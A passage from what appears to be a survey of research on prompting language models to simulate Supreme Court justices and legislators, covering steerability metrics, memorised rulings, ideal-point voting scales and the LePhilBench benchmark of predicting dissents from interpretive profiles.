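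Dierking and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts a question as steerable only if the model follows both of two opposed instructions. Under this rule the collapsed model scores 0 out of 30, while a model answering at random would pass about a quarter of the cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inflated baseline by pairing each majority opinion with a dissent, so that a model told nothing about the judge scores exactly 50%.

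A related correction is to calculate a model's accuracy separately for each answer category and average the results, so that a common answer doesn't dominate the score. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) asked OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1 to predict the most common survey answers of various American groups. Its accuracy was 66.3% when every question counted equally but 49.0% when every answer category counted equally.

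All of this assumes that someone has identified the cases where the schools diverge before running the model. Split decisions are an unreliable source of such cases because the justices do not always divide by school, as *Yates* shows. Experts would have to work out what each school's method implies in each case, and they will sometimes disagree.

### The right direction, by the right amount

Steering also has to move the model's answers towards the school's. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the distance between the model's default answers and those of the people it is meant to represent, then subtracting the distance that remains after steering. A positive result means the prompt helped. For a decision with two possible outcomes, the distance can be the difference between the model's probability of choosing one of them and the people's.

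Suppose textualist judges uphold 70% of a set of criminal convictions, and a model without a stance prompt upholds 50%. The distance is 0.2. If a textualist prompt raises the model's rate to 60%, the distance falls to 0.1 and the improvement is 0.1. If the prompt raises the rate to 95%, the distance grows to 0.25 and the improvement is −0.05. In the second case, the prompt moves the model in the right direction but so far that it resembles real textualists less than it did without the prompt, which could happen if the prompt produces a caricature of the school.

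The comparison has to use evidence from outside the model, such as votes or expert rulings. If a second model grades the answers, both may share a caricature of textualism. Matching the overall rate is also not enough, since a model could uphold exactly 70% of the convictions and still uphold the wrong ones.

### Reasons that lead to the result

The reasons in a simulated opinion should support its conclusion, and they should be reasons the school accepts. Zhang and colleagues have a test for the first requirement, in which a second model sees the question and the first model's written reasoning, but not the perspective the first model was told to adopt. If the second model could work out the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful. GPT-4.1's reasoning passed about 96% of the time. They also trained a much smaller model by rewarding only correct final answers. This made it more accurate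 than their other versions of the same model, but its reasoning passed 77% of the time on moral dilemmas and 70% on survey questions.

They then read 20 of the failed examples, and every one discussed several points of view, with phrases such as "on the other hand". Good judges often do the same, so a grader could mistake candour like Kagan's in *Yates* for inconsistency.

The test also misses the typical case of collapse, in which the model gives its default ruling and defends it in the school's vocabulary, because that ruling can still follow from the stated reasons. Evaluators therefore need to compare the model's arguments with those in the school's real opinions, for example by counting how often it uses each interpretive tool. They can also change the legal materials and see whether the ruling changes. If a model deciding as a textualist rests its ruling on one word of a statute, replacing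 that word should often change the result, but adding a committee report usually should not.

### Stability under rewording

Two prompts that describe the same stance in different words should lead the model to the same decisions. Some variation is unavoidable, so a useful test compares the effect of changing the stance with the effect of rewording it.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by rewriting complaints in the voices of different personas and measuring how much of a model's probability shifts between possible remedies. For Jev, one of the models tested, scoring the same text twice shifted about 2% of the probability, and reversing the order of the options shifted about 6%. The shift was 9.1% between two paraphrases in the same persona's voice and 9.2% between two in different personas' voices. Rewording therefore accounted for almost all of the apparent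 effect of the persona.

A small persona effect was desirable in that study, since a remedy should not depend on how the person complaining writes. In a test of stance prompts, the same numbers would mean that the stances had collapsed into one another. If the researchers had used only one paraphrase per persona, they could have mistaken the whole 9.2% for a persona effect. An evaluator of simulated judges should reword both the stance prompt and the case, and present the possible outcomes in both orders.

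### Disagreement within a school

Five simulated textualists should sometimes disagree. *Textualism's Defining Moment* identifies at least twelve kinds of choice that divide textualists in hard cases and that their theory does not clearly resolve. In *Which Textualism?*, Grove (2020) distinguishes formalistic textualism, which concentrates on the words and their immediate context, from flexible textualism, which also considers social context and practical consequences.

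*Bittner v. United States* (2023) shows how narrow such a disagreement can be. Federal law requires Americans to report certain foreign bank accounts, and allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for "any violation". The justices disagreed over whether one defective report covering many accounts is one violation or many. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, counted one violation per report. Barrett dissented, joined by Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan. A model that gave all the textualists the same vote would have been wrong about at least two of them.

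An evaluator can calculate how often each pair of simulated justices joins the same opinion and check whether the close and distant pairs match those on the real Court. In the nonunanimous cases of the 2024 term, Thomas and Alito joined the same opinion 81.6% of the time, Thomas and Kagan 41.0%, and Gorsuch and Kavanaugh 37.8%. These rates are lower than the voting agreement in the previous section because they count shared opinions.

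Random variation doesn't meet this requirement. A model that picks its votes partly by chance will produce disagreement, but no consistent difference between its "Gorsuch" and its "Kavanaugh." Longer descriptions of each judge may not fix this. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that more complex personas behaved more alike, and that added detail often made a simulation less accurate. The study simulated members of the public, so the results could differ for judges with long published records.

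### Cases the model has not seen

A model asked to decide *Bostock* as Gorsuch may just reproduce what Gorsuch wrote. Many models were trained on the Court's famous opinions and a great deal of commentary on them. A stance prompt is only useful if it also works for cases that were not in the model's training data.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measures how much case law models remember. In its test, a model reads a passage from an opinion and picks the correct statement of what a cited case held. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time when given only the citation. But a model that remembers a case may not rely on that memory. Another model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, scored 73.8% with the real names and citations and 73.3% with fictitious ones. Changing the names is an easy check, but it would do little to disguise a case with distinctive facts, such as one about a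 fisherman who threw undersized grouper overboard.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model recalling an outcome it was supposed to forecast. The model was asked to predict the result of a 2018 appeal over social security benefits using only earlier information. It drew on records of the decision itself and gave the outcome that did not happen a probability of zero. An analysis limited to the earlier information gave that outcome 15%. Such leaks were less common in legal forecasts than in the study's other tasks, because most of the legal predictions relied on older precedent and procedural history.

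The description of a case can also reveal its result. Judges write their statements of fact after deciding, and may emphasise whatever supports the decision. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of British employment tribunals, a human expert found text that revealed the outcome in 25.6% of the test claims. Facts taken from the parties' briefs or the lower court's record are less likely to reveal the result.

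The cleanest test uses decisions issued after the model's training data ends, but the Supreme Court issues few each year. In the 2024 term it issued 58 full opinions, of which 39 were not unanimous, and the schools' methods will have led to opposite results in only some of those 39. Researchers who want a hundred unseen cases on which the schools disagree must wait several years, use lower-court decisions, or write new cases and ask experts how each school would decide them.

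## Models' votes compared with recorded votes

The simplest test asks a model to vote as a Supreme Court justice, without specifying a stance or a person, and compares its votes with the recorded ones. This measures the model's default view as a judge, which a prompt that specifies a stance then has to change.

### Forty models and sixteen justices

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 40 models to vote in 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. The prompt began "Pretend you are a U.S. Supreme Court judge ruling on the following case" and then described the case. In most cases the model could answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". The prompt mentioned no method of interpretation, and the models gave no reasons.

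The researchers combined these answers with the votes of the 16 justices who served in the period and estimated an ideal point for every justice and model on one scale. Votes alone do not determine which end of the scale is conservative, so the researchers fixed Scalia on the positive side and Ginsburg on the negative side.

Scalia, Thomas and Alito were at the conservative end, with Roberts and Kennedy slightly to their left. Every model was to the left of all five. The models nearest the centre included GPT 5.4 Mini, Nemotron 3 120B and GLM 5 Turbo. Four others, among them Calme 3.3 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, were further left than Jackson.

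On this scale, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Gorsuch were closer to the centre than Roberts, so a model to the left of Roberts is not necessarily to the left of every conservative justice. This order is odd, because the Martin-Quinn scores for 2024 put Gorsuch well to the right of Roberts. One likely reason is that this method gives each justice a single position for the whole period, so Roberts's more conservative early years count as much as his recent ones.

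Aldahoul and colleagues also directly counted how often each model voted with the Democratic and the Republican appointees. The models clustered more tightly than the justices, and most models agreed with both groups of appointees at similar rates.

They then measured how often each model switched sides. They scored a vote +1 if it matched the usual vote of the Republican appointees and −1 if it matched that of the Democratic appointees, and calculated the variance of the scores. If a model sides with the Republican appointees in a share p of cases, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for a model that always picks the same side and 1 for an even split. The median variance for the models was 0.99, or a split of about 55 to 45. For the justices, they scored whether each one voted with the other appointees of the same party. The median variance was 0.30, which means voting with those appointees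 about 92% of the time.

The models look moderate on the Court's scale mainly because their votes don't consistently favor either side. The same models gave consistently liberal answers to survey questions about policy. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a case rarely shows which side is the conservative one. That is plausible, since few people could guess the liberal position in a dispute about pension plans from a short description. But inconsistent votes don't prove that the models were guessing. A model that applied textualism without regard to party might also split 55 to 45, and without written reasons nobody can tell it from a model that guessed.

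Models' answers also group tightly in criminal sentencing. Gazal's *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Every model deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and the article suggests that models can sentence more accurately than judges. But a program that always gave the average sentence would also beat the judges on this measure, and it couldn't simulate a severe or lenient judge.

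### Unanimous cases, missing votes and "Neither"

Unanimous cases narrow the gap between a model's agreement rates with Democratic and Republican appointees. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are unanimous and a model votes with the justices in 70% of them. In the other 50, all the Democratic appointees vote one way and all the Republican appointees the other, and the model joins the Democratic side 60% of the time. Over all 100 cases, it agrees with the Democratic appointees 65% of the time and with the Republican appointees 55% of the time, so the gap is 10 points, compared with 20 in the divided cases alone. However, unanimous cases shrink the gaps between justices in the same way, so they do not explain why the models are closer together than the justices are.

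A model that often gets these easy cases wrong can appear extreme on the ideal-point scale. The formula assumes that the chance of a conservative vote rises or falls steadily from one end of the scale to the other. If every justice from Ginsburg to Scalia votes to affirm, a model that votes to reverse does not fit anywhere between them. The estimate must either attribute the vote to chance or place the model beyond Ginsburg or Scalia.

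This may be what happened to the four models that scored further left than Jackson. All four are small, and there is no obvious reason why weak models should be the most liberal judges. The study's results on Congress add to the suspicion. Llama 3.2 1B was again among the most liberal models on a scale estimated from 1,221 bills, but it was among the most Republican-leaning by a count of its agreement with each party in the Congress of 2023 and 2024.

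Of the 1,749 cases, 305 (about 17%) have no recorded votes by individual justices, because they ended in unsigned orders, summary rulings or decisions about whether to hear an appeal. The models' votes in these cases help to place the models relative to one another, but not relative to the justices.

Some justices, such as Scalia and Jackson, never sat together, so their relative positions depend on colleagues who overlapped with both, and in this study also on the models, which could vote in every case. A typical case has nine votes from justices and up to forty from models, so the models have a large influence on the estimated case terms, which help to place the justices. If much of the models' voting is scatter, their influence could also have contributed to Gorsuch's odd position. It would be safer to estimate the scale from the justices' votes alone and then place the models on it.

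Unlike the models, the justices also could not answer "Neither". Eight of the 40 models gave that answer in more than half the cases, and the researchers left them out of the published chart. They also left out Sandra Day O'Connor, who had only 12 cases in the period. The models in the chart could still have answered "Neither" in up to half the cases. If a model did so in the most contested ones, its position on the chart is based on the less contested cases, which reveal little about it.

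The models' votes were fairly stable when Aldahoul and colleagues changed the order of the permitted answers in the court cases. Agreement between each model's votes under different orders ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers tested rewording only on survey questions. The original survey prompt told the model to pretend to be a voter. Answers to it had an average agreement of 0.77 with answers to reworded versions and 0.72 with answers to a prompt that dropped the pretence.

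The instruction to be a judge might have had a large effect on the models' votes in court cases. GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 120B were among the most liberal models when they answered as voters, but among those nearest the centre when they voted as justices. The questions differed as well as the role, so the size of the role's effect can't be determined from these results. A fair test would give a model the same cases with and without the instruction to be a judge.

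### Where the lean comes from

Aldahoul and colleagues also looked for the source of the models' political lean by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. They tested three model families, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, rather than on court cases. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first.

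Strong Democrats average about −3 on the survey's scale for 2022 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Instruction tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points in the Democratic direction, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. All three tuned versions finished at about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2024 questions the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points. The base models mixed liberal and conservative positions at least as much as the median voter did, but tuning made their answers about as consistent as those of strong partisans.

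A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, supported every proposal when "support" came first and opposed every proposal when "oppose" came first, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The other three mostly kept their answers when the order changed, so their central positions don't result only from picking the first option.

The tuned models' consistency on survey questions largely disappeared when they voted on cases, so the shift from tuning may not carry over to their default views of legal cases. Testing this would require giving the cases to both the tuned and untuned versions of each model.

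*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at the text that models learn from before tuning. It used 32 Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, which political scientists had turned into survey questions. One question asked whether states can prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had sided with the churches, and 77.4% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats agreed with the ruling. At least 1,500 people answered each question. Eight instruction-tuned models answered each question 30 times, across six wordings.

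To measure which way the training text leaned, the researchers searched five large public collections for documents containing keywords from each case. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in the Dolma collection. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1, strongly against the Court's decision, to 5, strongly in favour. On a sample of 80 documents that people also rated, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and theirs was 0.68.

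Answers from two versions of OLMo, a model trained on Dolma, correlated with Dolma's leaning at 0.63 and 0.57. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the public's answers. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its answers correlated at 0.48 with those of Democratic respondents and at 0.53 with the leaning of RedPajama, a collection that resembles its training data. Xu and colleagues tested whether these two correlations differed and could not rule out that they were the same, so ranking such figures without testing the difference can mislead.

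The evidence that training text causes the lean is weaker than the correlations suggest. Only the OLMo models had trained on exactly the collection the researchers examined. GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also correlated with Dolma and RedPajama, so the correlations may reflect what most internet text has in common. Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the eight models studied.

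Xu and colleagues looked for a similar link with the tuning data and found no significant one. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Aldahoul and colleagues, because tuning can shift a model's answers on subjects that the tuning examples never mention. A correlation of 0.63 also accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the answers.

The survey questions ended with "What do you think?", which invites a citizen's opinion. Judges sometimes vote against their personal opinions, as Kagan did in *Yates*. A model's answers to these questions may therefore not reliably predict how it would decide the same cases as a judge.

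### Nine small models for nine justices

A researcher can simulate a particular justice by training a model on that justice's writing. *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023) did this with GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, for the nine justices who sat together from 2010 to 2016. Hamilton first trained one model on the Court's unanimous cases from those years, then trained nine copies of it, each on one justice's opinions from 2003 to 2016. Each copy received the subject area and a short description of a case, and wrote an opinion followed by a decision for or against the party appealing. The majority of the nine decisions counted as the Court's ruling.

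The simulated Court was right in 60% of 96 test cases. A single model trained on the Court's majority opinions got 54%, and the best statistical models of the time reached about 70%. The nine versions differed in how well they predicted their own justices.

| Justice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Samuel Alito | 65% |
| Ruth Bader Ginsburg | 62% |
| Clarence Thomas | 59% |
| Stephen Breyer | 58% |
| John Roberts | 57% |
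| Elena Kagan | 56% |
| Anthony Kennedy | 54% |
| Sonia Sotomayor | 51% |
| Antonin Scalia | 50% |

With 96 cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so only the Alito and Ginsburg models were clearly better than a coin flip. The Scalia model was right exactly half the time, even though it was trained on Scalia's explanations of his method, and few justices have explained theirs as often or as vividly.

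Hamilton noticed that accuracy tended to be higher for justices who more often opposed overturning precedent, with a correlation of 0.56. He concludes that conservative justices are more predictable, and that their conservatism comes from ideology more than from legal reasoning. The data cannot support this, because a correlation across only nine justices has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and Ginsburg ranks second in accuracy while Scalia ranks last.

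Another weakness is that some case descriptions may have hinted at the result. Hamilton had a different model condense them from the syllabus, a summary the Court publishes with its decision.

In its written opinions, GPT-2 invented precedents and mixed up the details of real ones. The system as a whole still predicted votes slightly better than chance, so a simulated judge can get some votes right even when its legal reasoning is nonsense.

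### Questions and opinions in a justice's name

Newer models can play a justice without special training. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* gave five of them transcripts from 62 cases and asked what a given justice would say to the lawyer next. One prompt supplied only the justice's name, and another added a written profile of the justice's philosophy and politics. The profile made no noticeable difference to how hostile or friendly the questions were.

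That result is weak evidence of interpretive stance, because a textualist and a purposivist can question a lawyer equally hard, one about the placement of a comma and the other about a committee report. The subject of the questions would be better evidence. The researchers sorted the questions by type and found that the models concentrated on one or two types, often statutory interpretation, whereas the real justices covered a wider range.

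The profiles may also have been misleading. Kagan's calls her "a pragmatist and living constitutionalist" and does not mention textualism, although she wrote one of the Court's best-known textual arguments, a dissent in Yates v. United States arguing that a fish is a "tangible object." A model that followed this profile closely could vote less like Kagan in a statutory case than one given only her name.

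The researchers also had GPT-4o write 50 remarks in which a lawyer contradicted the justice's known political views. In one, the lawyer tells Barrett that schools must teach children about the spectrum of human identity even if it challenges traditional beliefs. The simulated justices pushed back less than 10% of the time. The researchers expected real justices to object, but they had no real responses for comparison, and some justices might let such remarks pass. Still, simulations of Barrett and Sotomayor that both accept whatever the lawyer says are not much use for rehearsal.

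Human raters still found the simulations realistic. In paired comparisons of realism, questions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools had a win rate of 55.6%, against 41.1% for the justices' actual remarks. A simulated response can seem more realistic than the transcript because real justices spend some of their turns on housekeeping, which is dull to read. At least one result suggests that the simulations captured differences between individual justices. GPT-4o asked a higher share of neutral questions as Roberts than as Alito, which matches earlier research on the two men.

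In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) got models to sound much more like real judges by personalising each one to an individual judge who writes in Hebrew. They first trained each model to continue the text of its judge's decisions, then trained it on artificial requests and answers made from the same decisions. This combination beat other personalisation methods on similarity of vocabulary, style and meaning, and the output was indistinguishable from the judges' own reasoning.

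All of these scores compare texts, so a simulated decision can score as very similar to the real one and still reach the opposite result. For example, "the appeal is allowed" and "the appeal is dismissed" differ by one word. A collapsed model that imitated the judge's manner could therefore do well on all these scores.

A more direct check is to run the same model on the same cases with and without the judge's identity. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) fine-tunes versions of Google's Gemma 4 to predict outcomes, and includes the judge's identity in the prompt for only some of them. The difference in their accuracy shows how much the identity adds. Even a large gain would not prove that a model had learned the judge's philosophy, because during fine-tuning it could have learned only that the judge usually rules a certain way.

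### Members of the European Parliament

Legislators are a better test of what a name contributes, because researchers have tested names separately from other descriptions. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members in 47 votes held in 2024. Each prompt described a member and included speeches for and against the proposal, with the speakers' names and parties removed. The researchers chose Llama 3 because its developer's stated training cut-off was before the first vote, so the results should not have been in its training data. They also tested Qwen 2.5, whose cut-off is not public.

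The predictions were scored with weighted F1. For each kind of vote, F1 combines the share of predictions of that kind that were right with the share of real votes of that kind that the model predicted. The weighted version averages these scores according to how common each kind of vote is. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" would score 0.666. In the best simulation, which scored 0.793, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was given a short list of facts about each member and reasoned in writing before voting. When the model had to vote straight away, the score fell to 0.772.

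Without a persona, the larger versions of Llama and Qwen both voted for all but four of the 47 proposals. These default votes were closest to the positions of the centre-left and liberal groups, whose members were among those the personas predicted best. The personas did worst at predicting members of the far-left and far-right groups. A partly collapsed model would produce this pattern, because its errors are concentrated among people who disagree with its default view. In a simulation of the Supreme Court, such a model would be most likely to mispredict the justices furthest from its usual rulings.

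Kreutner and colleagues then replaced the speeches with versions that used the same information to argue the opposite side. The overall score fell from 0.772 to 0.753. Personas from the centre mostly kept their votes, but those from the far left and far right voted against proposals much more often than before. The researchers take this as evidence that models cannot hold a position far from their default. They ask for a more controlled test because the rewritten speeches may also have differed in length or style.

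The smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.681 when the persona contained only the member's name, barely better than always predicting "for". It scored 0.722 when the national party was added, and 0.728 with the full persona, which also included age, gender, birthplace, country and political group. Adding the party therefore accounted for 0.041 of the 0.047-point gain.

Given only a name, the model mentioned the correct political group at least once for 150 of 653 members. Its predictions for those 150 still improved when the prompt stated the facts about them explicitly. This suggests that a model that can identify a member from the name does not necessarily use that information when it predicts their vote.

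### Does a name supply a philosophy?

A justice's name gives a model much more information than the name of an ordinary member of the European Parliament. A large model has probably been trained on many of Justice Alito's opinions, news reports of his votes, and years of commentary. When prompted to decide a case as Alito, it could apply his method, follow his conservative reputation, or reproduce his actual vote in that case from its training data. In most cases all three produce the same vote, so a high score with the name in the prompt does not show which one the model relied on.

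If a case was decided after a model was trained, the model can't have memorized the justice's vote, but it could still predict a conservative vote from the justice's name or politics. A researcher can prevent this by describing the justice's method and leaving out both. The next section covers a related approach, predicting votes with names withheld.

A researcher could also give the model a name and a method that conflict, such as Alito's name with a description of Breyer's purposivism. If the votes stay the same when the description changes, the model is relying on the name. This test would measure how much a described stance affects the votes when the model has an easier clue, though it would be a poor way to simulate either justice.

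Gorsuch would be a good subject for such tests because his votes fit the liberal-to-conservative line poorly. In cases where he votes differently from the other conservatives, a model's accuracy should drop noticeably if it relies only on which president appointed him, and drop less if it has learned his approach to text.

The results from the European Parliament suggest that the political clue may often be enough on its own. The profiles in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* combine that clue with the interpretive method. Researchers could test whether a word like "originalist" changes any votes by running each profile once without the politics and once without the method, on new cases where the two point to different votes.

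## Recognising a stance in opinions and predicting votes from it

The obvious source for a profile that describes a justice's method without giving the name is the justice's own opinions. A model that uses them must first recognise a stance in the legal reasoning, then predict how someone with that stance would vote in a different case. The fullest test of both steps is LePhilBench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026. Earlier researchers tested only the first step.

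### Spotting formalism in a paragraph

For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues had four law students label 2,748 paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions. Two of the labels came from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's distinction between a formal style, in which rules decide cases and policy is for the legislature, and a grand style, in which judges keep improving the rules in light of social and economic conditions. A third label covered paragraphs that showed neither style. The students needed weeks of practice to become consistent, and their agreement reached only 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

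GPT-4 received the students' instructions in three forms and got F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.45, averaged over the labels. With definitions alone, it found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it labelled formal were formal. LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model trained on legal text, scored 0.70 after further training on the students' labels. Thalken and colleagues concluded that researchers still needed large sets of expert labels for this kind of work.

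That conclusion is now dated. Ringe's *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) tested four recent models on decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court, one of the few such tests outside the United States. The models had to decide, among other things, whether a sentence contained an argument from a provision's wording, its context, the legislature's intent or its underlying principles. Given only written instructions, they averaged F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.79. These were yes-or-no questions, which are easier than choosing among three labels, so the scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

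Ringe also shows why classifying a legal argument is hard even for a careful reader. In one sentence of a German election case, the court points out that a section of the electoral act uses the word "redetermination". This is an argument from context, because the court is interpreting a different section, as the preceding sentence shows. Read alone, the sentence looks like an argument from wording.

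### Fourteen questions about an opinion

For LePhilBench, Zheng and colleagues collected 489 Supreme Court cases from December 2005 to June 2025. Each case has exactly one majority opinion and one dissent, so it supplies two opposing arguments about the same facts. From these they chose 110 test cases, taking the five most recent majority opinions and the five most recent dissents by each of the eleven justices who had written the most opinions. Each test case has a yes-or-no legal question that its two opinions answer in opposite ways.

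A law professor helped design fourteen dimensions for describing an opinion. Each offers two competing views and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three of the dimensions contrast textualism with purposivism, originalism with living constitutionalism, and formalism with pragmatism. Others concern precedent, equality, deference to government, and whether individual rights should give way to public interests. The most political dimension contrasts limited government and traditional values with active government and progressive change.

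Three annotators answered all fourteen questions for all 220 opinions, each spending more than an hour per case. Two had studied law as undergraduates at the same American law school, and the third was a master's student in legal theory in China. Any two of them gave the same answer 69.1% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.474. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, so the annotators' agreement was slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect.

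Ten recent models then answered the same questions, and they agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Text against purpose and formalism against pragmatism were among the five easiest dimensions. On those five, agreement ranged from 76.4% to 81.2% between annotators and from 75.3% to 78.9% between models and annotators. The hardest dimension was whether the law should treat everyone the same or correct for disadvantage, with agreement of 50.8% between annotators and 48.2% between models and annotators. The political dimension was almost as hard, at 53.3% and 53.7%.

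When a model and an annotator differed, the model had usually answered "hard to say" where the annotator picked a side. This was the most common mismatch for seven of the ten models. The other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, more often picked the opposite side. All ten models picked a side less often on the questions that divided the annotators.

Current models can label an opinion about as well as law-trained students can. This is a real improvement on GPT-4, but the standard is not demanding, since the students disagree with each other three times in ten. The categories are also coarse. Ginsburg's opinion in *Yates*, the fish case, used mostly textual tools to reach the result a purposivist would want. An annotator could defensibly put it on either side of the ninth dimension, and neither label would help much in predicting Ginsburg's vote in a case where textual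 tools went against the purposivist result.

### From past opinions to a forecast

In the second half of the benchmark, a model predicts a justice's vote in a case. It first labels the opinions the justice wrote before that case. On the ninth dimension, for example, a textualist opinion counts as −1, a purposivist one as +1 and an unclear one as 0. Zheng and colleagues then average the labels that are not zero. A justice with eight textualist opinions, two purposivist ones and five unclear ones would score (−8 + 2) / 10, or −0.6. Because unclear opinions are left out, a justice with one textualist opinion and fourteen unclear ones would score −1, the most textualist score possible, on very little evidence.

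The model next receives a summary of the facts, the legal question, definitions of the fourteen dimensions, and the justice's fourteen scores. It then predicts the justice's answer. The prompt leaves out the justice's name and the side the justice took. It also includes instructions to use the profile only where it is legally relevant and not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome.

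For comparison, each model also makes the prediction without a profile. The prompts for the majority's author and the dissenter are then identical, but the correct answers are opposite, which produces the 50% baseline. This is the best feature of the design, because a model that has memorised the outcome of every case but learns nothing from the profiles cannot score above 50%.

The benchmark measures prediction only. At no point does the model have to adopt a philosophy and decide the case itself.

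### Why models still miss most dissents

Without a profile, the ten models gave the majority's answer 90.9% of the time on average. With a profile, they were right about 82.9% of the majority opinions and 40.6% of the dissents, or 61.7% overall. The profile lowered their accuracy by 7.9 points on majority opinions and raised it by 31.4 points on dissents, for an overall gain of 11.7 points.

| Model | Gives majority's answer, no profile | Accuracy on majority opinions | Accuracy on dissents | Overall accuracy |
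|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.8% | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 92.7% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 92.4% | 84.5% | 49.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 81.5% | 48.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 88.2% | 35.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.7% | 86.4% | 37.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 85.2% | 74.2% | 46.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 76.7% | 76.4% | 37.0% | 56.7% |
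| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.9% | 86.4% | 20.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.5% | 82.7% | 20.3% | 51.5% |

These figures also show how often the models told two opposed justices apart. A model that always gave the same answer for both would be right about exactly one of them in each case, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. The models' accuracies add up to 123.5% on average. The extra 23.5 percentage points are the share of cases in which the models were right about both justices, minus the share in which they were wrong about both.

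The models were therefore right about both justices in at least 23.5% of cases and at most 40.6%, which is how often they were right about the dissenter. So in between 42% and 77% of cases, they predicted the same answer for two justices who had disagreed. For GPT-5.6 Luna the range is 62% to 97%, which is close to ignoring the profile.

To predict a dissenter's vote correctly, a model usually has to give up the answer it would otherwise have given. Most justices are in the majority by definition, so a forecaster who knows or suspects how a case came out should start from the majority's answer. In a 6–3 case, the odds are two to one that an unnamed justice was on the winning side, so a profile should change the forecast only if it is more than twice as typical of the dissenters as of the majority. LePhilBench tests one author from each side, so always predicting the majority's answer is wrong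 half the time, even though it would be a sensible strategy for the whole Court.

The profiles also leave out a lot, including how a justice would choose between two textual arguments, which a textualism score of −0.6 doesn't show. Gorsuch and Barrett are both textualists, but in *Bittner*, the case about unreported foreign bank accounts, Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion and Barrett wrote the dissent. Even a model that represented textualism perfectly would have difficulty distinguishing them on that dimension alone.

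The models' scores differ more because of how readily a profile changes their first answer than because of their knowledge of the rulings. Without a profile, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave the majority's answer more than 90% of the time. With a profile, Gemini correctly predicted more than half of the dissents and Sonnet about a fifth. Smaller differences deserve little weight, since with only 110 cases, chance in which cases were chosen could shift a model's overall score by five or six points.

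When Zheng and colleagues halved the weight of an opinion for every five years of its age, the average gain was 11.9 points, about the same as with equal weights. Adding opinions that the justice had joined without writing separately raised the gain slightly, to 12.7. Using only the most recent clear label on each dimension cut it to 8.8, as one would expect if a single opinion is a poor guide to a judge's outlook.

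### Rulings the models already know

An accuracy of 90.9% is suspiciously high. Always giving the more common of the two answers would match the majority in 57.3% of the test cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that, without a profile, the models mostly recall what the Court decided. The newest case dates from June 2025 and the models came out in 2026, so their training data could easily include the rulings and the commentary that followed.

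Forecasts of unseen cases suggest what a model can do without relying on memory. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. He kept the whole test term out of training because cases from one term share circumstances, such as the mood among the justices, so training on some would give the model an unfair advantage on the rest. The model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes. A website that pools people's predictions reported accuracy of 80% on votes and 76% on outcomes for the same term.

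Stiglitz's model drew on the briefs, the lower court's decision and the transcript of the oral argument. The models in LePhilBench had only a summary of the facts and a question, yet Claude Opus 5 matched the Court 96.7% of the time. High accuracy is possible in some kinds of case without recalling the outcome. Stiglitz reports 90% for decisions issued in June, which often divide the justices along ideological lines. The summaries could also contain hints, as the statements of fact in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* did. But it is hard to believe that either explains 96.7% accuracy, which recall explains easily.

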